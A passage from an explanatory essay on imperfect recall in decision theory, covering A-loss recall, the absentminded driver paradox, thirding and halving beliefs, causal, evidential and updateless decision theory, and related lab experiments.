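A-loss recall does not guarantee a policy that is also best in situations the plan never reaches. In the original road problem, where the agent picks the road and R can yield 4, the best plan is to take the short road and choose R. If the agent took the long road by mistake, it would do best to go on and choose L, which yields 3. But L is the wrong choice after the short road, and at the end the agent cannot tell which road it took. Kline shows that no policy in this problem is best at every information set, including the unreached ones. With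 occurrence memory such a policy always exists, and he proves that one can find it by giving every action a small probability of happening by mistake, solving the problem, and letting those probabilities shrink to zero.

### Three simple memories

Kline's theorem applies to any memory that determines an agent's information sets, including the agent state of a learned policy. The conclusions below come from applying the theorem, and Kline does not state them. They assume that the task has a finite number of steps and that the policy does not change during the run.

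**A log of observations that omits actions** leaves the best plan consistent. Suppose the agent makes one decision after each observation and keeps all its observations in order. Any two histories with the same log have then passed through the same information sets, one for each earlier version of the log. The agent therefore has occurrence memory, and hence A-loss recall. If its policy is deterministic, it can also reconstruct its missing actions by applying the policy to each earlier log, unless the policy was retrained partway through the task.

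**A window holding only the latest observations** generally gives no such guarantee. Suppose a delivery robot learns from a sign which of two entrances is open, drives through several junctions, and must pick an entrance after the sign has dropped out of its window. Its own actions don't determine what the sign showed, so A-loss recall fails. If the same window can recur during one run, the robot is also absentminded. However, if the environment always starts in the same state and contains no randomness, only the agent's own actions can separate two histories, so even a very short window satisfies A-loss recall if the agent also has a step counter.

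**A summary that drops an early observation regardless of what the agent did** fails for the same reason as the window, even if it keeps everything else. Suppose an agent reads which of two databases is in use, makes some decisions, and then continues from a summary that omits this fact. The two possible histories, one for each database, can contain the same actions and lead to the same summary. By the theorem, some payoffs would then lead the agent to depart from its best plan. Likely examples are payoffs under which the right later action depends on the database, as the right call depended on the coin.

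The timing of the loss also matters. If the summary drops the observation before the agent makes any decision, the agent is in the same position as the coin-caller who never saw the toss, and it can still have perfect recall. Forgetting the result of an action can also be harmless, provided the result was certain. An agent that opens one of two files, then forgets both its choice and what it read, can work out what it read from its plan, but only if it knew in advance what each file contained.

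### What A-loss recall saves in computation

A-loss recall also makes the best plan easier to find. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) describes how to compute a *best response*, a player's best policy when everyone else's behaviour is fixed. The algorithm splits the information sets just enough to restore perfect recall, solves this easier problem by working backwards from the end, and translates the solution into a policy for the forgetful agent. The translation always succeeds, because a pure plan never reaches two points whose actions might conflict. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tree, although the tree can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For forgetful agents in general, even without absentmindedness, the corresponding one-player problem is NP-complete.

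Gimbert and colleagues extend the fast method to problems that gain A-loss recall when one reorders the moves. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss, presses one of two buttons, forgets both, and then guesses how the coin landed. A correct guess scores 3 for heads and 2 for tails, and the buttons have no effect. The guess cannot depend on the toss, so the best plan is the same if the agent guesses first. The reordered problem has A-loss recall. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the tree to detect whether such a reordering exists.

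But reordering the moves on paper does not make the plan easier to keep. The best plan here is always to call heads, for an expected payoff of 1.5. In the real order, an agent that has just seen tails would rather call tails, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. Kline's theorem applies to the agent's actual order of moves.

Gimbert and colleagues also prove that combining sequences of actions, as well as reordering them, can convert every problem without absentmindedness into an equivalent one with A-loss recall. But the equivalent problem can be much larger. They construct a family of problems whose size grows with n², while the smallest equivalent problem with A-loss recall grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ.

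Against an opponent, the advantage depends on which player forgets. In a zero-sum game, the highest payoff a player can guarantee can be computed in polynomial time if that player has perfect recall and its opponent has A-loss recall, but the problem is NP-hard if the roles are reversed. A player may need to randomise to avoid being predictable, and a forgetful player that randomises can no longer infer its past actions from its plan.

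Čermák and colleagues show that the best probabilities can then be irrational numbers even when all payoffs are rational. The game may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, add that solving games with A-loss recall is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which is to decide whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is smaller than a given number.

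## The absentminded driver

Kline's theorem does not guarantee that an absentminded agent will still prefer its best plan when it reconsiders. Piccione and Rubinstein used a story about a man driving home to show how the agent's preference can change. The story has one information set and three possible outcomes, and game theorists still disagree about how to interpret it.

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he must leave the motorway at the second exit, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one, so he cannot tell which exit it is. He knows this while he is planning in the bar.

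### Two answers without randomising

If the driver has to commit to one action for every exit, he has two plans. Exiting takes him off at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, and continuing takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Continuing is the better plan, though neither gets him home.

He then reaches an intersection. His plan takes him past both, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is twice what he gets by continuing. Yet his goals haven't changed and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

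Planning to "exit" is not time consistent either. A driver who follows that plan never gets past the first intersection, so he must be at the first, where he ought to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because two plausible principles conflict in it. One is that nobody needs to recheck an optimal plan unless their information or preferences have changed. The other is that a rational agent maximises its expected payoff at every moment, given its beliefs.

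### What randomising adds

Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, drawing afresh each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

$$U(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when the driver continues with probability p = 2/3 at each intersection. He then takes the first exit on 1/3 of his trips, gets home on 2/9 and ends up at the motel on 4/9. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection yields 5/4, while tossing one coin in the bar and sticking to the result yields ½, the average of the payoffs from always exiting and always continuing.

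Isbell's result, that randomising can be strictly better only under absentmindedness, has a short proof. Without absentmindedness, every run passes through a given information set X at most once. The probability of each outcome then contains at most one of the probabilities π(a | X) that the policy gives to the actions at X, and the expected payoff is linear in them:

$$U(\pi)=g+\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,g_a$$

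Here g and the g_a do not depend on what the policy does at X, so putting all the probability at X on the action with the largest g_a cannot lower the payoff. Repeating this at every information set produces a pure policy at least as good as the original. The driver's payoff is not linear in p, because the driver can use p twice in one trip.

To show the converse, we can assign 1 to a run that takes different actions on two visits to the same set, as in the button problem, and 0 to all others. No pure policy can produce that run.

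The benefit of randomising also depends on the driver having no memory to use instead. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a driver whose only goal is the second exit faces the same problem as the button-presser. Randomising is best for this problem among policies without memory, but when policies can use memory, a randomising policy is never the only best one.

### Beliefs at an intersection

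To judge his plan while on the road, the driver needs the probability that he is at the first intersection. Under the best plan, he reaches the first intersection with certainty and the second with probability 2/3. The usual formula would divide both numbers by the probability of reaching the information set, which is 1, so his beliefs would add up to 5/3. Piccione and Rubinstein consider two ways to correct this.

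*Thirding beliefs* are in proportion to the expected number of visits to each point:

$$\mu(h\mid X)=\frac{P(h\mid\pi)}{\sum_{h'\in X}P(h'\mid\pi)}$$

For the best plan, they assign a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first intersection. This matches the long-run frequency, since three in five of the intersections the driver reached over many trips would be first ones.

*Halving beliefs* keep the probability of each complete run, given that it reaches the set, and divide it equally among the run's visits. If n(z) is the number of times run z visits X, then

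$$\mu(h\mid X)=\frac{\sum_{z\ \text{through}\ h}P(z\mid\pi)/n(z)}{\sum_{z\ \text{through}\ X}P(z\mid\pi)}$$

Under the best plan, the driver takes the first exit with probability 1/3, and that trip includes one intersection. The other two possible trips have a combined probability of 2/3 and include two intersections each. Splitting each trip's probability equally among its intersections gives the first intersection a probability of 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

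The terms "thirding" and "halving" come from a simpler problem, in which a fair coin determines whether an agent faces a decision once (heads) or twice (tails). Thirding beliefs assign probability 1/3 to each of the three possible visits, while halving beliefs assign 1/2 to the visit after heads and 1/4 to each visit after tails. The two definitions agree whenever there is no absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein work mainly with thirding beliefs but find both definitions reasonable.

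### Reconsidering the whole plan

Suppose that the driver, on reaching an intersection, can choose a new probability q of continuing there and at any intersection still to come. If he believes with probability α that he is at the first, his expected payoff is

$$W(q)=\alpha\,(4q-3q^2)+(1-\alpha)\,(4-3q)$$

The first bracket is the value of the whole trip, and the second is the value of what remains after the first intersection. The best choice is q = (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if that is negative. With the thirding belief of 3/5, the driver would continue with probability 1/3 instead of the planned 2/3, which raises his expected payoff at the intersection from 8/5 to 9/5. With the halving belief of 2/3, he would choose 5/12. He keeps his original plan only if he is certain he is at the first intersection, a belief that Piccione and Rubinstein consider unreasonable.

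The change looks worse from the bar, because a driver who continues with probability 1/3 throughout earns 1 on average, while the original plan earns 4/3.

A time-consistent policy must be the best choice given the beliefs it produces. Under a plan that continues with probability p, the thirding probability of being at the first intersection is 1/(1 + p), and the best new probability of continuing is q = 2/3 − p/2. The new probability q equals p only when p = 4/9.

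| Planned probability of continuing | Expected payoff from the bar | Thirding belief in the first intersection | Best new probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The only optimal policy is therefore not time consistent, and the only time-consistent policy earns 4/27, or about 0.15, less per trip on average. With halving beliefs, the policy that passes the same test is p = ½, which is closer to the optimal policy but still earns less.

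An optimal plan can fail in the same way even if it involves no randomising. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses L or R at two points that it cannot tell apart, and then again at a third point that it can recognise. Choosing L all three times is worth 1, L followed by two Rs is worth 3, and every other sequence is worth 0. The best plan is always to choose L, which is worth 1. But when the agent following this plan is at one of the first two points, it considers both equally likely, and switching to R for all remaining choices appears to be worth 1.5.

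The driver's valuation of his trip changes even if he keeps to the same plan. The best plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an intersection, given thirding beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein, in their reply to critics, credit Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern with pointing out that the driver would therefore consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while in the bar, but would refuse it on the road. The value rises because it is averaged over intersections instead of trips. A trip that continues past the first exit includes two intersections, so it counts twice, and only these trips have a nonzero payoff. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) accepts that the valuation changes but concludes that this gives the driver no real reason to abandon his policy.

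### Controlling only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reach a similar conclusion in *The Absent-Minded Driver* and deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection can decide only what he does there, and knows that the same reasoning would apply at the other. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other intersection as given and ask whether a different action at the current one would be better.

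Let the driver hold thirding beliefs and expect to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. His two actions are then worth

$$\text{exit: }\tfrac35\cdot 0+\tfrac25\cdot 4=\tfrac85$$

$$\text{continue: }\tfrac35\left(\tfrac13\cdot 4+\tfrac23\cdot 1\right)+\tfrac25\cdot 1=\tfrac85$$

Exiting and continuing give the driver the same expected payoff, so he has no reason to deviate from the plan of continuing with probability 2/3. No other policy has this property. If he expected to continue at the other intersection with a probability above 2/3, he would do better to exit now, and if he expected one below 2/3, he would do better to continue.

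Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper contains the same idea, which they credit partly to discussions with Aumann, under the name *modified multiself consistency*. Let V(a, π | h) be the expected payoff from taking action a once at point h and then following π, including on any later visit to the same information set. A policy π is modified multiself consistent if, at every information set X that it reaches, every action a that it uses there and every alternative a′ satisfy

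$$\sum_{h\in X}\mu(h\mid X)\,V(a,\pi\mid h)\;\ge\;\sum_{h\in X}\mu(h\mid X)\,V(a',\pi\mid h)$$

where μ stands for thirding beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal policy passes this test. Suppose that a policy fails because a′ is better than some action a that it uses. Shift a small probability ε from a to a′ throughout X. The expected payoff then changes by about

$$\varepsilon\sum_{h\in X}P(h\mid\pi)\,\bigl[V(a',\pi\mid h)-V(a,\pi\mid h)\bigr]$$

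because runs in which the shift matters on two visits contribute only terms of order ε². Thirding beliefs are proportional to P(h | π), so this sum is positive and the policy was not optimal.

The proof needs thirding beliefs. With the halving belief of 2/3, and the other choice still fixed, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so the driver would abandon the best plan. The proof also assumes that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test. The assumption fails, for example, for a driver who would recognise the first intersection but at the second could not tell which one he was at.

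A plan can pass the test without being optimal, as in the earlier example of the agent that goes left twice. Aumann and his co-authors accept this limitation. In their view, an absentminded driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out.

The approach can simplify modelling. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), one negotiator faces a version of the driver's problem in which the other's offers determine the payoffs. The best response chosen in advance is also optimal at every information set, so an analyst can find the equilibrium without specifying what the absentminded negotiator believes about the date.

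### Piccione and Rubinstein's rejoinder

Piccione and Rubinstein answered that Aumann, Hart and Perry had made a plausible assumption but had not shown it to be the only reasonable one. They also refused to dismiss the version without randomising, since a driver may have no random device. In that version, treating the choice at the other intersection as fixed does not remove the inconsistency. If the driver expects to continue at the other intersection, exiting at this one is still worth 2, while continuing is worth 1.

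Piccione and Rubinstein also object more generally to treating the present choice in isolation. Aumann and his co-authors had said that controlling the action at another intersection would take wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking what "mysterious psychic process" persuades a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

In another scenario, the driver does control his later choices. A computer program runs at every intersection and calculates the rational probability of continuing. Before it acts, the driver can type Y to accept its answer or N to replace it permanently with a program that continues with some other probability p*. Suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and the driver believes he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection. If p* is 1/3, typing N has an expected payoff of 9/5, while typing Y has only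 8/5. An answer of 4/9 is the only one he would never want to replace, whatever the value of p*.

The scenario shows that the choice of test depends on what the driver is able to do, but the gain from typing N depends on a doubtful belief about where he is. A driver disposed to type N would have done so at the first intersection, and the prompt would not have appeared at the second. If such a driver sees the prompt, he is therefore at the first intersection, and switching to 1/3 reduces his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1. Halpern proposed in 1997 that a driver reviewing his plan should assume that he is at the first intersection. Under this assumption, the best plan is consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the inference makes sense only for a driver who wants to change his plan, since a driver who confirms it could also be at the second intersection.

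Piccione and Rubinstein did not resolve the problem themselves. In their original paper, they call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they say that neither assumption about control is valid in all cases.

### One driver or two

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to how Piccione and Rubinstein drew the decision tree. He argues that no information set should contain two decision points on the same path, and that a model that allows this violates basic assumptions of decision theory. In his alternative model, two agents act for the driver, one at each intersection. Each agent is equally likely to act first, does not know whether it is first or second, and takes the other's behaviour as given.

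If one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability r, their common expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12\,p\,(4-3r)+\tfrac12\,r\,(4-3p)$$

The first agent is indifferent between its actions exactly when r = 2/3, so the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike is the driver's best plan. The game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. That pair gets home half the time and has an expected payoff of 2, more than any policy available to the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has described a different problem. They also doubt that any driver would think of himself as two people, each equally likely to be called on first.

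According to Deck and Sarangi, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller had pairs of people play Gilboa's game in 2002. When partners changed at random, play came close to the randomised equilibrium, but people who kept the same partner learned to have one partner exit and the other stay.

In his 1997 comment *More Absentmindedness*, Barton Lipman rejected the search for a single correct model of how a forgetful agent sees its situation. He described a driver who assumes that the policy he picks now will also govern his later choices. For this driver, the only consistent answer is to continue with probability 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Lipman also gave arguments that it is reasonable to depart from the best advance plan. He showed that Gilboa's model leads to the same calculations as the model of Aumann and his co-authors. The two camps therefore recommend the same behaviour but disagree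 about whether the driver's tree is a legitimate description.

### Whether decision theory can represent the case

That dispute arises because the driver's uncertainty does not fit Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty. In that theory, an agent chooses between acts without knowing the state of the world, and the state does not depend on the act. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "being at the second intersection" is not such a state, because it depends on what the driver does at the first. They mention, but do not endorse, the possible solution of no longer applying expected-payoff maximisation to beliefs like the driver's about which intersection this is.

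*Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (Rapsch, 2024) develops a general theory of sequential decisions in which policies are acts in Savage's sense and a random draw selects the tree the agent faces. In this theory, no path can cross an information set twice. Rapsch calls this the *Heraclitus property*, after the saying that nobody steps into the same river twice. The result might suggest either that absentmindedness makes no sense in standard decision theory or that the theory is less general than it appears.

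Rapsch avoids both conclusions by separating the driver's story from Piccione and Rubinstein's model of it. Their tree does not fit standard theory, but Gilboa's description of the same story does. In *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), Rapsch shows that Gilboa's version has perfect recall and imperfect information, because each agent acts only once and so has nothing to forget, but doesn't know its position. However, Gilboa's game also contains the equilibrium worth 2, which an analyst has to rule out separately by requiring both agents to behave alike.

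### What people do

Experimenters have tested whether people depart from their own plans as the paradox suggests. The main difficulty is making participants forget a decision they made a few minutes earlier.

Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, used distraction to make students absentminded. They gave 54 students handheld computers in busy places such as a student union. In each of 30 five-second rounds, a student saw a road map with three payoffs, chose to exit or stay, and also had to match a letter to earn ten cents. Each map appeared twice, with the student's first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. In a later memory test, students correctly identified an average of 7.5 out of 14 maps, compared with the 7 expected from guessing.

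One map had payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, which are the driver's payoffs plus one. On this map, 65% of the students took the first exit, the worst outcome. The students later made a single choice that applied to both exits. Deck and Sarangi found that 54% planned to stay when making this single choice but had earlier left at the first exit.

A weakness of this comparison is that students could in effect randomise between their two separate choices on the road, but had to pick one action in the planning stage. They also often exited when no theory recommended it. On a map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, staying on the road is better both when planning in advance and for a driver who thinks they are equally likely to be at either exit, yet 64% took the first exit.

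Levati, Uhl and Zultan, in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, let people randomise in both stages. The participants, 144 students in Jena, filled a virtual urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. In the planning stage, they filled one urn for both intersections. In the action stage, each map came up twice among 144 decisions, and they filled an urn each time. The experimenters applied no time pressure and relied on the number of similar maps to make people forget.

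In half the sessions the first urn applied to the first intersection and the second urn to the second. In the other half the computer assigned the two urns in random order, so that even someone with a perfect memory could not know where a choice would count. Within each half, some participants also had to guess which intersection they were at and bet on the guess. One of the ten main payoff sets was the driver's own, multiplied by ten. For that set, participants put in the following average numbers of "continue" balls:

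| Version of the experiment | Planning stage | Action stage |
|---|---|---|
| urns in order, no guesses | 77 | 53 |
| urns in order, with guesses | 78 | 44 |
| urns in random order, no guesses | 80 | 76 |
| urns in random order, with guesses | 74 | 69 |

The best plan is to put in 67. A driver who planned this and then re-optimised the whole plan, with the beliefs appropriate to this experiment, would put in 33. The average was lower in the action stage than in the planning stage for all ten payoff sets in all four versions, and 37 of the 40 differences were significant at the 10% level. Across these payoff sets, the probability of continuing in the action stage was 69% of the planned probability when the urns applied in order, and 85% when the order was random.

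People therefore exited more than they had planned, but not necessarily for the reason that troubled Piccione and Rubinstein. Participants who guessed that they were at the second intersection exited more often, even when the order was random and the guess was worthless. Some of them also continued on maps where the first exit had the highest payoff, which would have been right only if they knew they had already passed it. Levati and her colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. That would produce a gap between plan and action even if nobody re-optimised the rest of the trip. The gap was also much smaller under random order, which leaves less for re-optimisation to explain.

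## Beliefs and decision rules that support the best plan

Whether the absentminded driver keeps to his plan depends on where he thinks he is and on what he thinks his present choice implies about his choice at the other intersection. Philosophers have two standard views on the second question. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent evaluates an action by its effects. The driver's choice at one intersection does not affect how he decides at the other, so he treats the other decision as fixed. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent evaluates an action by what it should expect if it takes that action. The driver reasons identically at both intersections, so exiting now is evidence that he exits whenever he faces the choice. He therefore evaluates each option as if it applied to every visit.

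An ex ante optimal policy always passes the causal test if the agent has thirding beliefs, and always passes the evidential test if it has halving beliefs. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove both results in a common notation in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

### Deviating once, with thirding beliefs

Piccione and Rubinstein called the causal test with thirding beliefs "modified multiself consistency". To prove that optimal policies pass this test, they shifted a little probability from one action to another. Tewolde and colleagues express the effect of such a shift as a derivative of the expected payoff.

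The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the expected payoff U(π) is a polynomial in the action probabilities. Suppose a run takes action a on k of its visits to the information set X. Its probability then contains the factor π(a | X) k times, and by the product rule its derivative has k terms, one for each of those visits. Each term is the probability of reaching that visit, multiplied by the probability of the rest of the run once the agent has taken a there. Let V(a, π | h) again be the expected payoff from taking a once at point h and following π afterwards. Adding the terms for all runs gives

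$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \pi(a\mid X)}=\sum_{h\in X}P(h\mid\pi)\,V(a,\pi\mid h)=N(X)\sum_{h\in X}\mu(h\mid X)\,V(a,\pi\mid h)$$

N(X) is the expected number of visits to X, and μ stands for thirding beliefs, which are P(h | π) divided by N(X). The last sum is what a causal agent with these beliefs expects from taking a on this one occasion.

If π is optimal, no action at X has a larger derivative than the actions π uses. N(X) is the same for every action, so no single deviation looks better to the agent.

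If the driver continues with probability x and exits with probability y, his expected payoff is 4xy + x². The derivatives are 4y + 2x for continuing and 4x for exiting, and both equal 8/3 under the best plan. Dividing by the 5/3 intersections he expects to visit per trip gives the familiar 8/5 for each action.

### Deciding for every visit, with halving beliefs

An evidential agent at X compares policies π′ that may differ from π at X but match it everywhere else. Halving beliefs divide the probability of a run z equally among its n(z) visits to X, so each visit has probability P(z | π′) / (n(z) P(X)), where P(X) is the probability of reaching X at all. Every visit in a run leads to the same final payoff u(z). The agent's expected payoff is therefore

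$$\sum_{z\ \text{through}\ X} n(z)\,\frac{P(z\mid\pi')}{n(z)\,P(X)}\,u(z)=\frac{1}{P(X)}\sum_{z\ \text{through}\ X}P(z\mid\pi')\,u(z)$$

The number of visits cancels out. P(X) depends only on what happens before the agent first arrives at X, so it is the same for every π′. The contribution of runs that miss X is also the same. The agent at X therefore ranks these policies as it would have before the start, so a policy that was best overall is still the best of them.

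For the driver, the formula gives 4p − 3p², the same expression he calculated in the bar, so the trip is worth 4/3 to him in both places.

The evidential result also holds for a driver who has no coin to toss. He compares continuing at every intersection, worth 1, with exiting at every intersection, worth 0, and keeps his plan to continue. The causal result requires an agent that can shift small amounts of probability between actions. Without a coin, neither of the driver's two plans passes the causal test.

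### The other two pairings

Each belief can also be paired with the other decision rule. The table shows how the plan of continuing with probability 2/3 fares under all four pairings.

| Decision rule and beliefs | Value of keeping the plan | Best choice at the intersection | Value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 1.60 | any, including the plan | 1.60 |
| EDT with halving | 1.33 | the plan | 1.33 |
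| EDT with thirding | 1.60 | continue with probability 0.53 | 1.67 |
| CDT with halving | 1.56 | continue for certain | 1.67 |

An evidential agent with thirding beliefs double-counts repeated visits, because it gives a trip with two intersections double weight and also treats its choice as settling what happens at both. An absent-minded driver who reasons this way values a probability p of continuing at (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. Evaluated before the trip, that policy earns an average of 1.28, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

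A causal agent with halving beliefs makes the opposite error. It counts the effect of only one choice at a time, but gives each visit in a two-intersection trip half of that trip's probability. The driver therefore underestimates his chance of being at the second intersection, where exiting would get him home, and prefers to continue. He is indifferent between exiting and continuing only if he expects to continue with probability 0.74, a policy whose expected payoff, evaluated from the bar, is 1.32.

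### Whether halfers face a paradox

Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that the driver's case remains paradoxical whichever of the two beliefs he holds. Schwarz (2008) argued in the draft *The Absentminded Driver* that there is no paradox for people with halving beliefs, whom philosophers call "halfers". These claims are compatible because they concern different calculations.

When Piccione and Rubinstein's driver reconsiders his whole plan, he keeps the belief about his location that he derived from the old plan. He therefore assumes that his choice determines what he will do later but is not evidence of what he has already done. This is why he abandons 2/3 even with halving beliefs.

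Schwarz lets the driver's beliefs change with the option he is considering. A driver who continues with probability p has a halving belief of 1 − p/2 that he is at the first intersection. Making only this correction would still lead him away from the plan, to a probability of about 0.58. The driver must also revise how likely he is to continue if he is at the first intersection. A trip that ends at the first exit puts all its probability there, while a longer trip puts only half of its probability there. Given that he is at the first intersection, the driver's probability of continuing is therefore

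$$\frac{p/2}{1-p/2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

With both corrections, the expected payoff is 4p − 3p² again, and the best choice is 2/3.

The second correction implies that, conditional on being at the first intersection, the driver gives a probability of only 1/2 to his coin telling him to continue. This is odd, because he has not yet tossed the coin and knows that it will tell him to continue with probability 2/3. Schwarz accepts this consequence as part of halving.

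His result also depends on evidential reasoning. If the driver treats his other choice as fixed, then under Schwarz's corrected formula he should continue for certain when he expects to continue with a probability below 0.74, and exit for certain when he expects a higher one, so no choice of coin is stable. The blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* also describes a reading of the driver's problem that stays unstable even if he can randomise. Schwarz tentatively suggests that even a causal driver should let the two choices vary together, since he is certain that they match. But that would make the causal calculation the same as the evidential one.

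Schwarz also criticises the causal defence of the best plan. The defence identifies 2/3 as the right probability but does not rank the alternatives, so it gives no guidance to a driver whose only coins have other biases. A driver who expects to use 2/3 at the other intersection is also indifferent between all his options at this one. He knows he would be just as indifferent there, so it is unclear why he should expect to use 2/3. The causal test can confirm that an agent has no reason to leave a plan, but it does not explain how he would reach that plan by reasoning at the intersection.

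Some policy would still satisfy the causal test if the first exit also led to a motel worth 1, contrary to another of Schwarz's objections. The driver's best plan would then be to continue with probability ½. If he expects to do that at the other intersection, exiting and continuing are both worth 2 at this one, as the general result implies.

### How the two results came together

Several people found parts of this result independently. Piccione and Rubinstein proved the causal part in 1997 without referring to causal decision theory. In 2010, Rachael Briggs used bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which gave halving and thirding their names, to argue that evidential decision theorists should halve and causal decision theorists should third.

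The online post *CDT=EDT=UDT* discusses how agents should reason about actions they don't take, and describes a later version by Jessica Taylor. In 2016, Taylor showed that in "memoryless Cartesian environments", where an agent responds only to its latest observation, every optimal policy passes the causal test with thirding beliefs. Caspar Oesterheld added the evidential counterpart in a comment. Memoryless Cartesian environments are essentially POMDPs in which the agent state is the current observation, so the result applies to reinforcement-learning policies that act without memory.

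Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer combined the two halves in a 2022 working paper, and Tewolde and colleagues used them to study how hard it is to compute such policies. The choice of decision rule may also affect how an agent should revise its beliefs. Schwarz has more recently suggested that in one variant of the coin problem, the right way to update may depend on whether one evaluates updating rules causally or evidentially.

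### Inferior policies that also pass

Both results show that the best policy passes, but other policies may pass too. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Wei Dai changed the driver's payoffs to 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for driving past both. The driver should never exit. But suppose he plans always to exit. He is then certain that he is at the first intersection, and if he continued just this once, he would exit at the second and get nothing. His plan therefore passes the causal test, even though it is worth 1 and never exiting is worth 2.

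Even the worst policy passes it. The expected payoff in this version is 1 − p + 2p², which has its minimum of 7/8 at p = ¼. The derivative is zero there, so the driver sees no gain from a single deviation in either direction. Both plans fail the evidential test, because it also covers large changes that apply to every visit. When a problem has only one information set, a policy passes the evidential test only if it is optimal.

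Tewolde and colleagues show that every optimal policy passes the evidential test with halving beliefs, and that every policy that passes this test also passes the causal test with thirding beliefs. Neither statement holds in reverse. In their example, an agent chooses L, C or R. After L, it faces the same choice again without knowing that it has already chosen. At another information set, it chooses X or Y. The sequence L, R, X gives a reward of 5, the sequence R, Y gives 1, and every other sequence gives 0.

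| Policy | Expected payoff | CDT with thirding | EDT with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 5/4 | passes | passes |
| always R, then Y | 1 | passes | passes |
| always C, then X | 0 | passes | fails |

An agent that always chooses C cannot earn anything by deviating once, because earning 5 takes both an L and an R. The evidential test detects the gain from mixing L and R on every visit, but it does not reject the policy of choosing R and then Y. Mixing in L gains nothing if the agent will still choose Y, and switching to X gains nothing if it always chooses R. To do better, the agent would have to change its behaviour at both information sets together. If the payoff of 5 were 5,000, the best policy would be worth 1,250, and the two inferior policies would still pass the same tests.

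Without absentmindedness, the agent visits each information set at most once per run, so the two tests coincide. Both then treat each information set as a separate self, so the inferior plan of going left twice passes.

The result can fail if an evidential agent tries to coordinate across information sets by treating its choice at one as evidence about its choices at others. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs a series of bets that exploits such agents when they have different but symmetric information at different decision points.

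When there are several players, the causal test is easier to satisfy than the evidential test. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in which each player's policy passes a generalised form of the causal test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that an equilibrium based on the evidential test may not exist, and that it is hard to determine whether a given game has one.

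### Choosing the whole policy in advance

An agent can avoid these inferior policies by evaluating its choices from the start of the problem rather than from the middle. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which grew out of discussions on the online forum LessWrong, takes this approach. An updateless agent works out which policy was best before the first action, then does what that policy prescribes for its present information set. An early version of the theory selected each action separately, while a later one selects the whole policy at once so that choices at different information sets are coordinated. The equilibrium that Halpern and Pass define uses a similar idea.

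The left-or-right agent would go right twice under this rule, and the driver would continue with probability 2/3. Neither would need a belief about its position, so the dispute between halving and thirding would not affect their choices.

The main objection is that an updateless agent must sometimes ignore what it now believes. *CDT=EDT=UDT* discusses a case with two transparent boxes, a small one containing $100 and a large one that may contain $1,000. The agent can take both boxes or only the large one. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent seeing both boxes full, and fills the real large box only if the simulated agent leaves the small one. The best policy to choose in advance is to leave the small box, which earns $1,000 instead of $100. But an agent that sees both boxes full seems able to take $1,100, and if it follows UDT it must give up the extra $100.

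The objection is weaker for agents that are merely forgetful. If an agent's choices are connected only through shared information sets, the best advance policy also passes the causal test with thirding beliefs and the evidential test with halving beliefs. An updateless agent that follows this policy therefore never does anything that an agent reasoning in either way would reject. It does worse only than an agent that could also change its later choices, as in the coin problem after tails.

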